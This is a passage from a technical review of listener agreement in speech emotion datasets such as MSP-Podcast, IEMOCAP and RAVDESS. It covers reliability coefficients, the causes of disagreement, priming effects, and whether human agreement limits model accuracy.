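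Martinez-Lucas and colleagues compared the two sets of labels on the 12,555 clips that the corpora share, and found correlations of 0.461 for valence and 0.530 for arousal. If both groups had been measuring the same thing, averages as reliable as those in the table should have correlated at about 0.8. Differences in procedure probably explain much of the gap. The people using joysticks had already heard the conversation leading up to each clip, whereas MSP-Podcast's listeners heard only the clip. Timing could matter too, since the researchers shifted all the joystick ratings by three seconds to allow for slow reactions, and the shortest clips last less than that. Good agreement within one group therefore does not guarantee that another group, listening in a different way, would give similar labels.

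### Experts who barely agreed

Agreement was far lower in *EMONET-VOICE* by Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025), although its six listeners had degrees in psychology. They rated 12,600 synthetic clips in four languages, which the researchers made by prompting an OpenAI speech model to act out 40 emotions. For each clip, the listeners saw the name of one emotion and marked it as absent (0), weakly present (1) or strongly present (2). Two listeners rated each clip, and a third usually rated it only if both had heard the emotion.

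Cronbach's alpha was 0.14, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.15. If that is the reliability of the average of two ratings, the reliability of a single expert's rating was about 0.07.

Schuhmann and colleagues argue that this disagreement reflects the complexity of perceiving emotion, not poor annotation, because experts can reasonably differ over the subtle distinctions in a list of 40 emotions. But the experts never had to choose from the list, so someone deciding whether a voice sounded bitter did not have to decide whether "contempt" would be a better word.

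Agreement was low even for broad, familiar emotions, at 0.21 for sadness, 0.16 for fear and 0.10 for disgust. The highest value for any emotion was 0.27, for embarrassment. This suggests that subtle distinctions between emotions were not the main problem.

Lopsided ratings are another possible cause. Schuhmann and colleagues write that the experts agreed strongly about concentration and bitterness, yet alpha was 0.10 for concentration and 0.03 for bitterness. This could happen if the experts gave nearly all of those clips the same answer. But elsewhere they list concentration among the emotions with substantial disagreement. The synthetic voices may also have failed to convey some emotions clearly.

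Cronbach's alpha is a doubtful choice here and may have understated the experts' consistency. It is designed for a fixed group of raters who all rate every item, but different experts rated different clips. In theory, the correlation between a model's predictions and the ratings cannot exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. Alpha for teasing was 0.27, which would limit the correlation to 0.52, but the six models that rated teasing had an average correlation of 0.62 with the experts. Some of the excess could be sampling error, since there were only 300 clips per emotion. Still, the ratings probably contain more information than an alpha of 0.14 would indicate.

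That would be a better defence of the dataset than the one its creators give. Complexity may well have contributed to the disagreement, but a low coefficient can't show that it did, because unclear instructions or careless experts would also lower it. Asking the experts to rate the same clips again some weeks later would help, because careless answers would change more than settled opinions.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

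Agreement figures vary widely across papers. *Style Amnesia* (2025) lists a Fleiss's kappa of 0.27 for IEMOCAP, a set of filmed conversations between actors, and 0.43 for MELD, a set of television clips. It also lists a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for CREMA-D, a set of acted recordings with an average of 9.8 listeners per clip. *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.857 among three listeners.

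The Vietnamese listeners could choose only angry, calm or panic. These are much easier to tell apart than, say, anger, disgust and contempt, which are all options in MSP-Podcast. If a researcher merged anger, disgust and contempt into one category, every disagreement among those three labels would become an agreement, without any change in what listeners heard. Kappa would usually rise, but not always, because merging categories also increases the agreement expected by chance.

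Agreement also depends on the speakers and recordings. Acted speech is easier to label, and listeners agree more when a corpus has many strongly emotional clips. This effect can be large. The two MSP-Podcast test sets came from the same project and used the same categories, but kappa was 0.294 in one and 0.510 in the other, a larger gap than the one between IEMOCAP and MELD.

The coefficient can make an even bigger difference. *Beyond Text* (2026) gives two coefficients for the same IEMOCAP labels:

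| | Krippendorff's alpha | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion categories | 0.279 | 0.273 |
| Arousal | 0.304 | 0.085 |
| Dominance | 0.271 | 0.014 |

For categories, alpha and kappa are about the same. For arousal, alpha is more than three times as high as kappa, probably because listeners often gave scores that were close but not identical, which kappa counts as complete disagreement. Reporting only alpha would make agreement about arousal look slightly better than agreement about categories, while reporting only kappa would make it look much worse.

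Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed that everyone use Krippendorff's alpha because researchers faced a confusing number of alternatives. This would remove one source of confusion, but categories, speakers and recordings would still differ. Coefficients are safer to compare when two groups label the same clips with the same instructions and options. Even then, researchers should report confidence intervals, as James recommends, because a small gap may be due to chance.

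### Where the cutoffs come from

Researchers often describe agreement with words such as "fair" or "substantial", which usually come from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. A kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect, so MSP-Podcast's kappa of 0.411 only just counts as moderate. The scale doesn't adjust for the number of categories or how common each one is, and James notes that researchers have never universally accepted the boundaries.

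A stricter convention requires 0.8 for data to count as reliable and treats 0.667 as the lowest tolerable value. Neither the categories nor the scales in MSP-Podcast meet that standard. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the convention to Krippendorff's 1980 book on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. Krippendorff remarked that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. Carletta helped bring the rule into computational linguistics in 1996, on the assumption that kappa and alpha were similar enough for it to apply to both.

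The cutoff began as an observation about research that looked for correlations between things people had coded by hand. It was not based on how much error a speech model can tolerate, let alone a screening test. Reidsma and Carletta argue that no single cutoff can work, because the pattern of disagreement matters as well as the amount. In their simulations, random mistakes did little harm to a model, but when a simulated annotator overused one label, the model's measured accuracy could be too high even with a kappa above 0.8. Krippendorff's original remark likewise applied only if the disagreement was random.

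## Why do listeners disagree?

Listeners disagree for four main reasons: the recording is ambiguous, listeners differ in lasting ways, the labelling procedure affects their answers, and individual listeners have lapses. For example, a woman who says "I suppose we'll have to start again" may sound halfway between sad and annoyed. One listener may hear sadness in anybody who speaks quietly, another may still be influenced by the sobbing in the previous clip, and a third may click the wrong button. The source of disagreement matters because systematic disagreement does the most damage.

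### Ambiguous recordings

*Demonstrating and Modelling Systematic Time-varying Annotator Disagreement in Continuous Emotion Annotation* (Atcheson, Sethu and Epps, 2018) provided early evidence that some disagreement comes from the speech itself. The study compared separate groups of annotators on RECOLA, a dataset in which people rate emotion from moment to moment. Disagreement within each group tended to occur at the same moments. Because the groups had only the speech in common, Atcheson and colleagues concluded that some moments are inherently ambiguous. At the time, researchers typically kept only the average rating, which discards this information. Differences in reaction time could explain part of the result, though. When a speaker's emotion changes suddenly, some annotators adjust their ratings sooner than others, so there will be brief disagreement within every group.

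A clip can also contain several emotions. The annotators in *SeedBERT* (2022) watched videos and agreed fairly well about which emotions were present, but much less about which was strongest. For one video, two chose happiness, two chose anger and one chose disgust. The happiness and anger voters relied on different parts of the sentence, while the anger and disgust voters interpreted the same part differently. Requiring a single label can therefore make people who noticed the same emotions appear to disagree.

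### Lasting differences between listeners

Some listeners use a rating scale differently from others. In *Investigating Affect Mining Techniques for Annotation Sample Selection* (2025), five Finnish listeners rated the same 2,000 clips. Rescaling each listener's ratings to have the same average and spread significantly improved agreement.

Category labels are harder to adjust. Four people labelled the speech of healthy volunteers for *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), a corpus for research on Alzheimer's disease. One gave non-neutral labels to 5% of the speech and another to 26%. Two experienced annotators listened for departures from each speaker's usual voice, while a newcomer said 90% of the work was following the guidelines.

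*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) found a similar pattern in text. It compared raters in GoEmotions, a large set of labelled texts, with others who labelled the same items. Some raters generally ticked more emotions. Raters also differed in which emotions they ticked together, so someone might often combine anger with annoyance but rarely joy with excitement. Rescaling can't remove differences like these, but a model can learn to predict individual listeners, as in *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025).

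Missing labels can look like disagreement too. Öhman and colleagues had three people label 1,677 passages from a Hemingway novel, but one of them named an emotion in only 184. On a score where 1 means identical labels, this person's agreement with one of the others was 0.08 over the whole book and 0.39 over those 184 passages. Those passages were probably also easier to label, since the other two annotators agreed more on them too.

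### How repeated ratings separate the sources

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for splitting the variation in ratings into parts. It works best when several listeners rate the same clips more than once. In this invented example, Ana and Ben rate the valence of four clips from 1 to 7, and do so again a few weeks later:

| Clip | Ana, first | Ana, second | Ben, first | Ben, second |
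|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The calculation starts with the variance due to inconsistency, which is half the average squared difference between the first and second ratings. Each pair of ratings differs by one point, so this variance is 0.5.

Subtracting Ben's average for each clip from Ana's gives gaps of −1, 2, 2 and 1. These gaps have a variance of 2 (dividing by one less than the number of clips), whereas they would be about equal if Ana were simply more positive than Ben. Inconsistency explains 0.5 of this variance. The remaining 1.5, or 0.75 per person, comes from how each person reacts to particular clips.

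Ana's overall average is 4 and Ben's is 3, a variance of 0.5. With only four clips, particular reactions and inconsistency would produce a variance of 0.25 by chance, which leaves 0.25 for a lasting difference in how positive the two people are. The clips have averages of 2, 3.5, 3.5 and 5, a variance of 1.5. Particular reactions and inconsistency account for 0.5 of this, and real differences between the clips, as these listeners hear them, account for the remaining 1.

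| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between clips that listeners share | 1.00 | 40% |
| One listener being more positive in general | 0.25 | 10% |
| A listener's particular reaction to a clip | 0.75 | 30% |
| Inconsistency in one listener's ratings | 0.50 | 20% |

Researchers can use these figures to predict the reliability of other designs, which *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* calls a decision study. One rating from one listener has a reliability of 0.40. Averaging one rating from each of five listeners divides the three unwanted parts by five and raises reliability to 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5/5) = 0.77. Averaging five ratings from the same listener raises it only to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.5/5) = 0.48, because that listener's general positivity and particular reactions stay the same across ratings.

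A real study would need far more clips and listeners, and it would still need each listener to rate each clip more than once. With only one rating, a listener's particular reaction to a clip can't be distinguished from a lapse. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has this limitation because it uses one rating for each combination of conditions.

Even when listeners rate the same clips more than once, the measured parts of their disagreement don't correspond exactly to its four sources. An ambiguous clip adds to the part from listeners' reactions to particular clips if they settle on different interpretations, and to the part from inconsistency if they keep changing their minds. Researchers have to vary the procedure to measure its effect.

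In *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, Lavan and Sutherland (2024) used this kind of design to study personality and other traits. German listeners heard 84 people say "Guten Morgen" and rated each voice twice. For trustworthiness, friendliness and competence, listeners' personal reactions to particular voices contributed about as much to the ratings as the differences between voices that listeners agreed on. With more natural speech from interviews, personal reactions contributed more for every trait. The split could differ for emotions, but these results suggest personal reactions to a voice can be large and fairly stable, at least within one session.

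Raters can also disagree because their general rating habits differ. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 29.1% of the variation studied, compared with 7.3% for differences between items. For two of the three annotators, leaving out that person's ratings changed which model ranked first.

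### Earlier clips influence later ratings

Affective priming is the influence of one emotional experience on how a person perceives the next. Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues looked for it in 890,851 annotations from an earlier release of MSP-Podcast in *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025). Listeners had heard mostly unrelated clips in random order. The researchers subtracted the average of other people's ratings of a clip from each listener's rating, then checked what that listener had rated in the previous two minutes.

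Listeners' ratings tended to continue in the same direction as their previous ones. When a listener's last three valence ratings were 1, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, the next was on average 0.687 points lower than other people's. The difference was close to zero after neutral ratings or at the start of a session. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues found the same pattern for arousal, dominance and emotion categories, and in a corpus of Mandarin podcasts.

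The figure of 0.687 may overstate the effect of priming. Someone who habitually gives low ratings will probably follow several low ratings with another, whatever she has just heard. So will someone who keeps clicking 1 without listening. A cleaner test would classify the earlier clips by how other people had rated them. Because the order was random, any remaining effect would then be due to the earlier clips.

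Martinez-Lucas and colleagues also estimated how much priming had affected each clip's label, and compared the most affected fifths of the corpus with clips whose estimated bias was near the middle. The scores below are concordance correlation coefficients for valence:

| Clips | Krippendorff's alpha | Model tested on these clips | Model trained on these clips, tested on the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
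| Most biased downwards | 0.327 | 0.638 | 0.397 |
| Most biased upwards | 0.257 | 0.566 | 0.339 |
| Little bias | 0.601 | 0.505 | 0.322 |

Listeners agreed much more about the clips with little bias, but models did worse on them. Training on biased labels also gave modestly better results. A model trained on a random sample scored 0.337, and scores varied by about 0.03 to 0.06 between runs.

The researchers could explain this only in part. They suspected that priming pushes labels towards the extremes and that models predict extreme emotions with more certainty, but their models predicted neutral speech with more certainty. Extreme labels for arousal and dominance were easier to predict when they were biased, which supports the first half of the idea, but valence showed no consistent pattern. The researchers also speculated that listeners without a recent emotional clip to compare against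 may respond to irrelevant things such as volume or accent.

Alternatively, the groups may have contained different kinds of clips. The project used emotion recognition models to find many of its emotional clips. If it had these labelled in batches, they would have appeared next to other emotional clips, and they would also be the clips that models recognise most easily. In any case, the test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, so a higher score does not show that the biased labels are closer to what speakers felt.

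### Why agreement can rise while validity falls

Random order at least means that listeners hear different clips before the one they are rating. Suppose a clip's correct valence is 4 and earlier clips can shift a rating by 0.7. If half the listeners have just heard sad clips and half have heard happy ones, they will disagree, giving ratings of 3.3 and 4.7, but their average will be correct. If all of them have just heard the same sad clip, they will all agree on a rating of 3.3, which is 0.7 too low.

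Errors that listeners share can raise the agreement coefficient for a whole corpus. If all listeners rate one clip too low and another too high, Krippendorff's alpha counts the gap between their ratings as a real difference between the clips.

Listeners who label a conversation in order, as they did for IEMOCAP, have all heard the same earlier turns. They also learn what the conversation is about and how the speaker usually sounds, which could make their labels more valid. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) tested how clip order affects labels in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*. Crowd workers heard clips from the MuSE monologues either in order or shuffled with clips from other speakers, and eight people rated each clip in each condition.

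Workers who heard the clips in order gave ratings slightly closer to the speakers' own than workers who heard them shuffled. For monologues recorded outside the exam period, the average gap was 1.12 points rather than 1.20 for valence, and 1.67 rather than 1.82 for arousal. But the workers agreed slightly less with each other when the clips were in order, with a spread in valence ratings of 1.14, compared with 1.07 when shuffled. A model given one clip at a time also predicted the shuffled valence labels better. A researcher who chose the procedure with the highest agreement or the best model score would therefore have chosen the shuffled labels, which were further from the speakers' self-reports.

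The speakers had rated whole sections, so workers who had heard more of a section had an advantage that may be unrelated to how well they judged individual clips. Still, Jaiswal and colleagues show that agreement among workers and closeness to the speakers' self-reports can move in opposite directions.

Context can increase or reduce agreement between listeners. Martinez-Lucas, Lin and Busso (2024), in *Analyzing Continuous-Time and Sentence-Level Annotations for Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared ratings of 2,884 clips heard alone with joystick ratings of the same speech heard within a conversation. Listeners agreed more about valence when they heard the conversation, but less about arousal. The paper also describes an experiment by Cauldwell in which the same listeners heard sentences as angry in isolation and neutral in context.

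### Voices with and without faces

Many datasets let listeners see the speaker, which helps them agree, at least about acted speech. In *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, ten people labelled each recording. For speech at normal emotional intensity, Fleiss's kappa was 0.41 with sound alone and 0.62 with sound and video. For strong emotion, it was 0.52 and 0.71, respectively.

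Seeing the face also changes which emotion people choose. *Stimulus Modality Matters* (Chou, Wu and Lee, 2024) used CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 acted clips with separate labels for voice only, face only and both together. Concordance with the labels from voice and face together was 0.573 for voice-only labels and 0.805 for face-only labels, so people who had both seem to have relied more on the face. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement, since even two groups who heard the same audio would not match perfectly.

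Chou and colleagues then trained WavLM, which receives only the sound, on different sets of labels. The scores run from 0 to 1 and take account of both missed emotions and false alarms:

| Training labels | Tested on voice-only labels | Tested on voice-and-face labels |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 0.712 | 0.642 |
| Voice and face | 0.649 | 0.708 |

The two kinds of label were about equally hard to learn, but a model's score fell by about 0.06 when its training and test labels came from different conditions. The same problem can arise when a researcher trains a model on IEMOCAP, whose evaluators watched video, and tests it on podcast clips that listeners only heard. Voice-only labels are the closer match for a system that screens phone calls.

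### When listeners disagree with themselves

The simplest way to find lapses is to play a listener the same clip twice. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), each batch of ten clips included one repeat and two clips to check the listener's reliability. Each listener could do at most 30 batches per project, which limited fatigue.

People often label the same recording differently the second time they hear it. Seventy-two people labelled 102 RAVDESS recordings, took a 20-minute break and labelled them again. The kappas between their first and second labels were between 0.70 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures include recordings with video, and some people may have remembered their answers, so self-agreement would probably be lower for voices alone after a longer break.

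In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023), sixteen people completed four text-labelling tasks twice, two weeks apart. The tasks included sentiment and offensive language, and used items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Participants gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases and agreed with each other in 66.7%.

If everyone had been equally unsure about each item and had answered independently in the two rounds, people would have agreed with each other as often as with themselves. They agreed with themselves about 7.5 percentage points more often, so lasting differences between people added only that much disagreement. Most of the rest would have occurred even if one person had answered twice, because of ambiguous items or inattention. A study that measured only agreement between people could have mistaken all the disagreement for differences of opinion.

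Separating ambiguity from inattention is harder. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that an item is subjective if people label it consistently when they repeat the task but disagree with each other, whereas low agreement of both kinds indicates an ambiguous item or poor work. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications did not predict the agreement figures, and the two researchers often classified items differently.

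Removing bad votes would probably not resolve the disagreement among listeners. In the acted Italian recordings, Giordano and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.476 with all votes and 0.501 with only the votes classed as good quality. The filter removed about 4% of the votes, and most of the disagreement remained.

### Culture, language, gender and mood

Cultural difference is the best-supported explanation. Laukka and Elfenbein pooled studies and found that listeners recognise vocal emotion better when the speaker comes from their own culture, so a culturally mixed group of listeners may disagree more. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) analysed judgements of expressions in videos, made by people in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest and by an international group. The international group had the lowest agreement for every emotion. This is only indirect evidence about voices,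 and the groups may have differed in ways other than culture.

Language is hard to separate from culture because people who share one often share the other. Listeners who don't understand the words lose part of the evidence, whatever their culture. Jaiswal and colleagues avoided the issue by hiring only native English speakers in the United States, so their labels are less informative about how other people would hear the same speech.

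In studies of gender differences, one person may label hundreds of clips, so a few unusual raters can make it look as if men and women differ in general. *Detecting gender differences in perception of emotion in crowdsourced data* (2019) offers a statistical test that accounts for repeated ratings by the same person. *Sensing Emotion in Voices* reports gender differences in ratings of short vocal sounds, but these differences may not carry over to sentences, where listeners can also use the words.

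There is even less evidence on how listeners' own moods affect their labels. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) lists emotional bias among the possible causes of disagreement. *Corpus Development for Affective Video Indexing* (2012) found that the time of day affected the arousal people reported after watching film clips, but not the valence. Those people were rating their own feelings, so the result does not show that a tired or unhappy listener judges other people's emotions differently. Researchers could test this by asking listeners about their mood before each session and repeating some clips on different days.

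## Does disagreement among listeners limit how accurate a model can be?

Disagreement among listeners does limit how well a model can match their labels, but the limit is higher than the rate at which listeners agree with each other, and it depends on how researchers score the model. Many researchers assume that a model can't agree with people more often than people agree with each other. On that assumption, if two listeners choose the same emotion for 55% of clips, no model could match a listener on more than 55%.

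Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) made the assumption their main hypothesis in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*. Annotators labelled more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive, and the researchers trained classifiers on the labels. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure both how well annotators agreed with each other and how well a classifier agreed with them.

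In some languages, the annotators' alpha looks like a ceiling on the classifier's. The Polish classifier's alpha rose with more training tweets, then levelled off at 0.536, just below the annotators' 0.571. The Slovenian classifier levelled off at 0.459, also below its annotators' 0.485. But the Bulgarian classifier reached 0.378, above its annotators' 0.367, and the German classifier exceeded its annotators' 0.344 even with little training data.

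Mozetič and colleagues blamed these exceptions on poor annotation and suggested ignoring the comparison when annotator agreement is below 0.4. That cutoff doesn't cover all the exceptions. A classifier for tweets about Dow Jones stocks slightly exceeded an annotator agreement of 0.438, and the Polish and Slovenian classifiers both exceeded their annotators on the F1 score, which penalises missed cases and false alarms.

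### A claim without a source

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to find out where the claim came from. They searched the literature on language processing themselves and hired a professional search service. They easily found papers that made the claim, some by leading researchers, but none cited any evidence for it.

Resnik and Lin wrote that agreement between people "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance", while Ormandjieva and colleagues called it an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier. Resnik and Lin's claim about measurement is easier to defend, because unreliable labels make it hard to tell two good models apart.

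Boguslav and Cohen also found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. The median agreement was 0.75, and the systems' median score was 0.836. Boguslav and Cohen were searching for such cases, so we can't infer from their results how common these are. Some of the comparisons may also be unfair, since most of the papers compared an F1 score with an agreement coefficient. The two are nearly equal when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark the names of diseases in long documents. But when there are only two labels to choose between, guessing gives a kappa of 0 and an F1 score of about 0.5.

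### Why a model can beat the agreement between people

Suppose listeners label clips as sad or neutral. For half the clips, 90% of listeners would choose one label and 10% the other. The other half are harder, and listeners would split 60% to 40%. A model always gives each clip the label that most listeners would choose.

Two random listeners agree on an easy clip if both choose the commoner label (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both choose the rarer one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), for a total of 82%. On a hard clip, the total is 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%. The model matches a random listener on 90% of easy clips and 60% of hard ones. The table also compares the model and a single listener with the majority vote of five other listeners:

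| | Easy clips | Hard clips | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random listeners agree | 82% | 52% | 67% |
| Model matches a random listener | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Listener matches the majority of five others | 89% | 54% | 71% |
| Model matches the majority of five | 99% | 68% | 84% |

The model agrees with a listener more often than two listeners agree with each other, because either listener may give an unusual answer and the model never does. Its advantage remains after correcting for chance. If sad and neutral are equally common overall, kappa is 0.34 between two listeners and 0.50 between the model and a listener.

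This model has an unrealistic advantage, since it always gives the more common label. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used simulations to test whether a model that learns from inconsistent labels can do the same. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes. Each item had a single number, and the higher the number, the more likely an annotator was to choose class 1. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, then learned from the training labels.

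Over 100 repetitions, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. Its average kappa with them was about 0.35 and its F1 score was 0.67, compared with 0.16 and 0.58 among the annotators.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They made one annotator more inclined than the other to choose class 1, varied how consistently the annotators applied their own rules, let the annotators use a cue that the model never received, and added randomness to the model's answers. The model still beat the annotators on average in 46 of the 54 combinations. In the other eight, the model lacked a cue that the annotators used, and in seven of those its answers were also partly random.

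Lasting differences between the annotators increased the model's advantage. When one annotator chose class 1 too readily and the other too reluctantly, the model learned a compromise, so its labels were closer to each annotator's than the annotators' labels were to each other.

A speech model that receives only audio may do worse than two listeners who also used the words or saw the speaker's face. Most older models lacked much of the information people use, so they usually scored below human agreement, and both tended to be low on difficult tasks. Richie and colleagues suspect that this pattern made agreement look like a ceiling on model accuracy, and they give the Twitter study as a possible example.

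### The ceiling for emotion categories

For any clip, each category has some probability of being a random listener's choice. A model that gives a category matches the listener with that probability, so the best it can do is to give the likeliest category every time:

ceiling for matching one random listener = average, over all clips, of the largest vote probability

In the example, this is (0.9 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.75. No model can exceed this accuracy unless it can predict which listener will give an unusual answer.

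The chance that two listeners agree on a clip is the sum of the squared probabilities of each category being chosen. This sum is less than the largest probability unless listeners are unanimous or split evenly among the categories they choose, so agreement between listeners is normally below the ceiling on a model's accuracy. A model that chose labels at random with the same probabilities as the listeners would, on average, match their agreement rate.

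The ceiling changes with the scoring rule, even if the clips and the model stay the same, so a ceiling reported without its scoring rule is incomplete. The model in the example matches one listener 75% of the time, the majority of five 84% of the time and the majority of 25 about 92% of the time. It would always match the label that most of the population would choose. If a model's probabilities are scored against listeners' votes with the logarithmic penalty described earlier, even perfect probabilities get an average penalty of 0.50 in this example. The F1 score has no equally simple ceiling, because it depends on how a model's mistakes are spread over the whole test set.

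The acted Italian recordings analysed by Giordano and colleagues allow a rough check of whether listener disagreement limits a model's accuracy on speech. Five listeners labelled each of 6,902 clips with one of seven categories. The published vote counts imply that two listeners agreed on between 54% and 57% of clips. The best model trained on the label with the most votes for each clip matched that label 74.6% of the time, averaged over the seven categories, which is more often than two listeners agreed with each other.

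A model also did better than people at naming the emotion the researchers had asked the actor to express. Individual listeners were right 66.4% of the time, the plurality of five listeners 79.1%, and the best model 82.5% on average. However, the model had trained on 4,142 clips with the answers supplied, while the average listener judged only about 42. Giordano and colleagues also picked the best models by their scores on the test clips, which makes those scores a little too high.

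Disagreement among listeners limits how accurate the listeners themselves can be. Suppose each clip has one correct label and, when one listener is right, another is at least as likely as usual to be right. If the average listener is right 80% of the time, two listeners will both be right at least 64% of the time, so they must agree at least that often. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses this reasoning to show that annotators' average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their agreement rate. For the Italian listeners, the limit is about 76%, and their accuracy was 66.4%. A model whose accuracy exceeds this limit is more accurate than the average listener, even if nobody can measure the listener's accuracy directly.

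Human agreement is still worth reporting for comparison. *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of automatic judges of speech, reports it as a reference and says that it is not a strict upper bound. It also warns against comparing each person with the majority of the others when there are only three raters. If two raters choose sadness and one chooses neutral, removing a sadness vote leaves a tie, which makes people look less consistent than they are.

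Current models of natural speech may be far from any of these limits. In the MSP-Podcast test set with 400 clips for each emotion, a kappa of 0.510 implies that two listeners agreed on roughly 57% of clips. The best model in the paper that introduced the corpus matched the plurality label on only 37.3%.

### The ceiling for ratings on a scale

For scales such as valence, a model's accuracy has a ceiling because unreliable measurement weakens correlations. *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* credits this result to Charles Spearman, who described it in 1910.

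Suppose a label is a clip's true score plus random error. The true score here is the average rating that all potential listeners would give, not what the speaker felt. Reliability is the share of the variation in the labels that comes from true scores. If a model predicts every true score perfectly, its covariance with the labels equals the variance of the true scores. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

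highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the labels)

If labels have a reliability of 0.5, even a model that predicts the true score perfectly would correlate with them at only 0.71. Ratings from two listeners, each with this reliability, would correlate at 0.5 because both sets contain error.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that the concordance correlation coefficient has the same upper limit. To reach it, a model's predictions must also have the same average and spread as the labels. Random error makes labels more spread out than true scores, so a model that gave the exact true scores would have a concordance of 0.67 when reliability is 0.5. Stretching its predictions to match the spread of the labels would raise the concordance to 0.71 but make every prediction except those at the average less accurate.

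Uto tested the formula on simulated essay scores from 0 to 10, measuring agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large gaps more heavily. At the highest level of error, agreement between two simulated raters was 0.482. Agreement between a perfect predictor of the true scores and the raters' average was 0.797, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.806.

Models also exceeded rater agreement on real essays written by people learning English. Pairs of raters agreed at 0.501 on average, while a standard language model reached 0.538 and a stronger one 0.685, though the stronger model's developers divided the data differently. The ceiling was 0.816, so anyone who treated the raters' agreement as the limit would have stopped working on this problem too early.

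Speech researchers have found similar gaps. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used fluency scores from about 80 trained raters for each of 140 English speeches, nearly all by learners. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.39 on average, and one rater's scores correlated with the group average at 0.62. An automatic scorer, which Uehara had not fitted to the ratings, reached 0.82 against the same average. With so many raters, the ceiling for correlation with the group average was 0.99.

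Some studies still use a ceiling that is too low. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compares single annotators with the combined ratings to estimate an upper bound, although it acknowledges that models may exceed that bound. Uehara's scorer beat the equivalent figure by 0.20. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which predicts how images make people feel, splits the raters into two random halves and uses the correlation between the halves' average ratings as the limit. For arousal in one set of images, this gives 0.69. The square root of 0.69 is 0.83, and the ceiling should be higher still, because averages over all the raters are more reliable than averages over half of them. The models were therefore further from the limit on arousal than the study reports.

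*VIPBench* (2026) tests how well models predict whether listeners think two recordings are of the same person. It uses a reliability of 0.705 as the limit on R², the share of variation a model explains. This is correct because R² is the square of a correlation, and the limit on the correlation is the square root of the reliability, 0.84.

For MSP-Podcast, the estimated reliability of five listeners' average rating was 0.84 for valence and 0.80 for arousal, which limits a model's score to about 0.92 and 0.89. The best model scored 0.63 on both scales.

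### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

Researchers have to estimate the vote probabilities for a real clip from a handful of votes, and small samples make listeners seem to agree more than they do. Suppose listeners are evenly split between sad and neutral, so that no model could match more than 50% of them. If three listeners vote, the larger side's share is 100% a quarter of the time and 67% otherwise. The estimated ceiling is therefore 75% on average, when the real one is 50%. With five votes, it is still 69%. The same bias affects the Italian recordings, where the largest vote share averaged 73%.

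In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) used a method called BACE to estimate the lowest error rate that any model could achieve when predicting the label given by one randomly chosen annotator. The main data came from GoEmotions, whose texts had an average of 3.41 annotators each. Inoshita grouped its 28 labels into seven categories (six emotions and neutral) and, in a separate analysis, into four.

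The raw vote shares gave an estimate of 0.258 for the lowest possible error rate with seven categories. A statistical correction for small samples raised the estimate from the same data to 0.391. The main classifier that Inoshita evaluated had an error rate of 0.388. It would already be as good as any model could be if the corrected estimate were right, but about a third of its errors would be avoidable if the raw estimate were right.

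In simulations with a known answer, the raw shares always gave too low an error rate and the correction always gave too high a rate. A third method, which uses patterns across the whole dataset to compensate for having only a few votes, was almost exactly right on average. On the real data, it gave an error rate of about 0.38, which would leave the classifier almost no room to improve. But the simulated votes came from the same kind of statistical distribution that this method assumes, an advantage it might not have with real annotators, so Inoshita was right not to rely on that figure.

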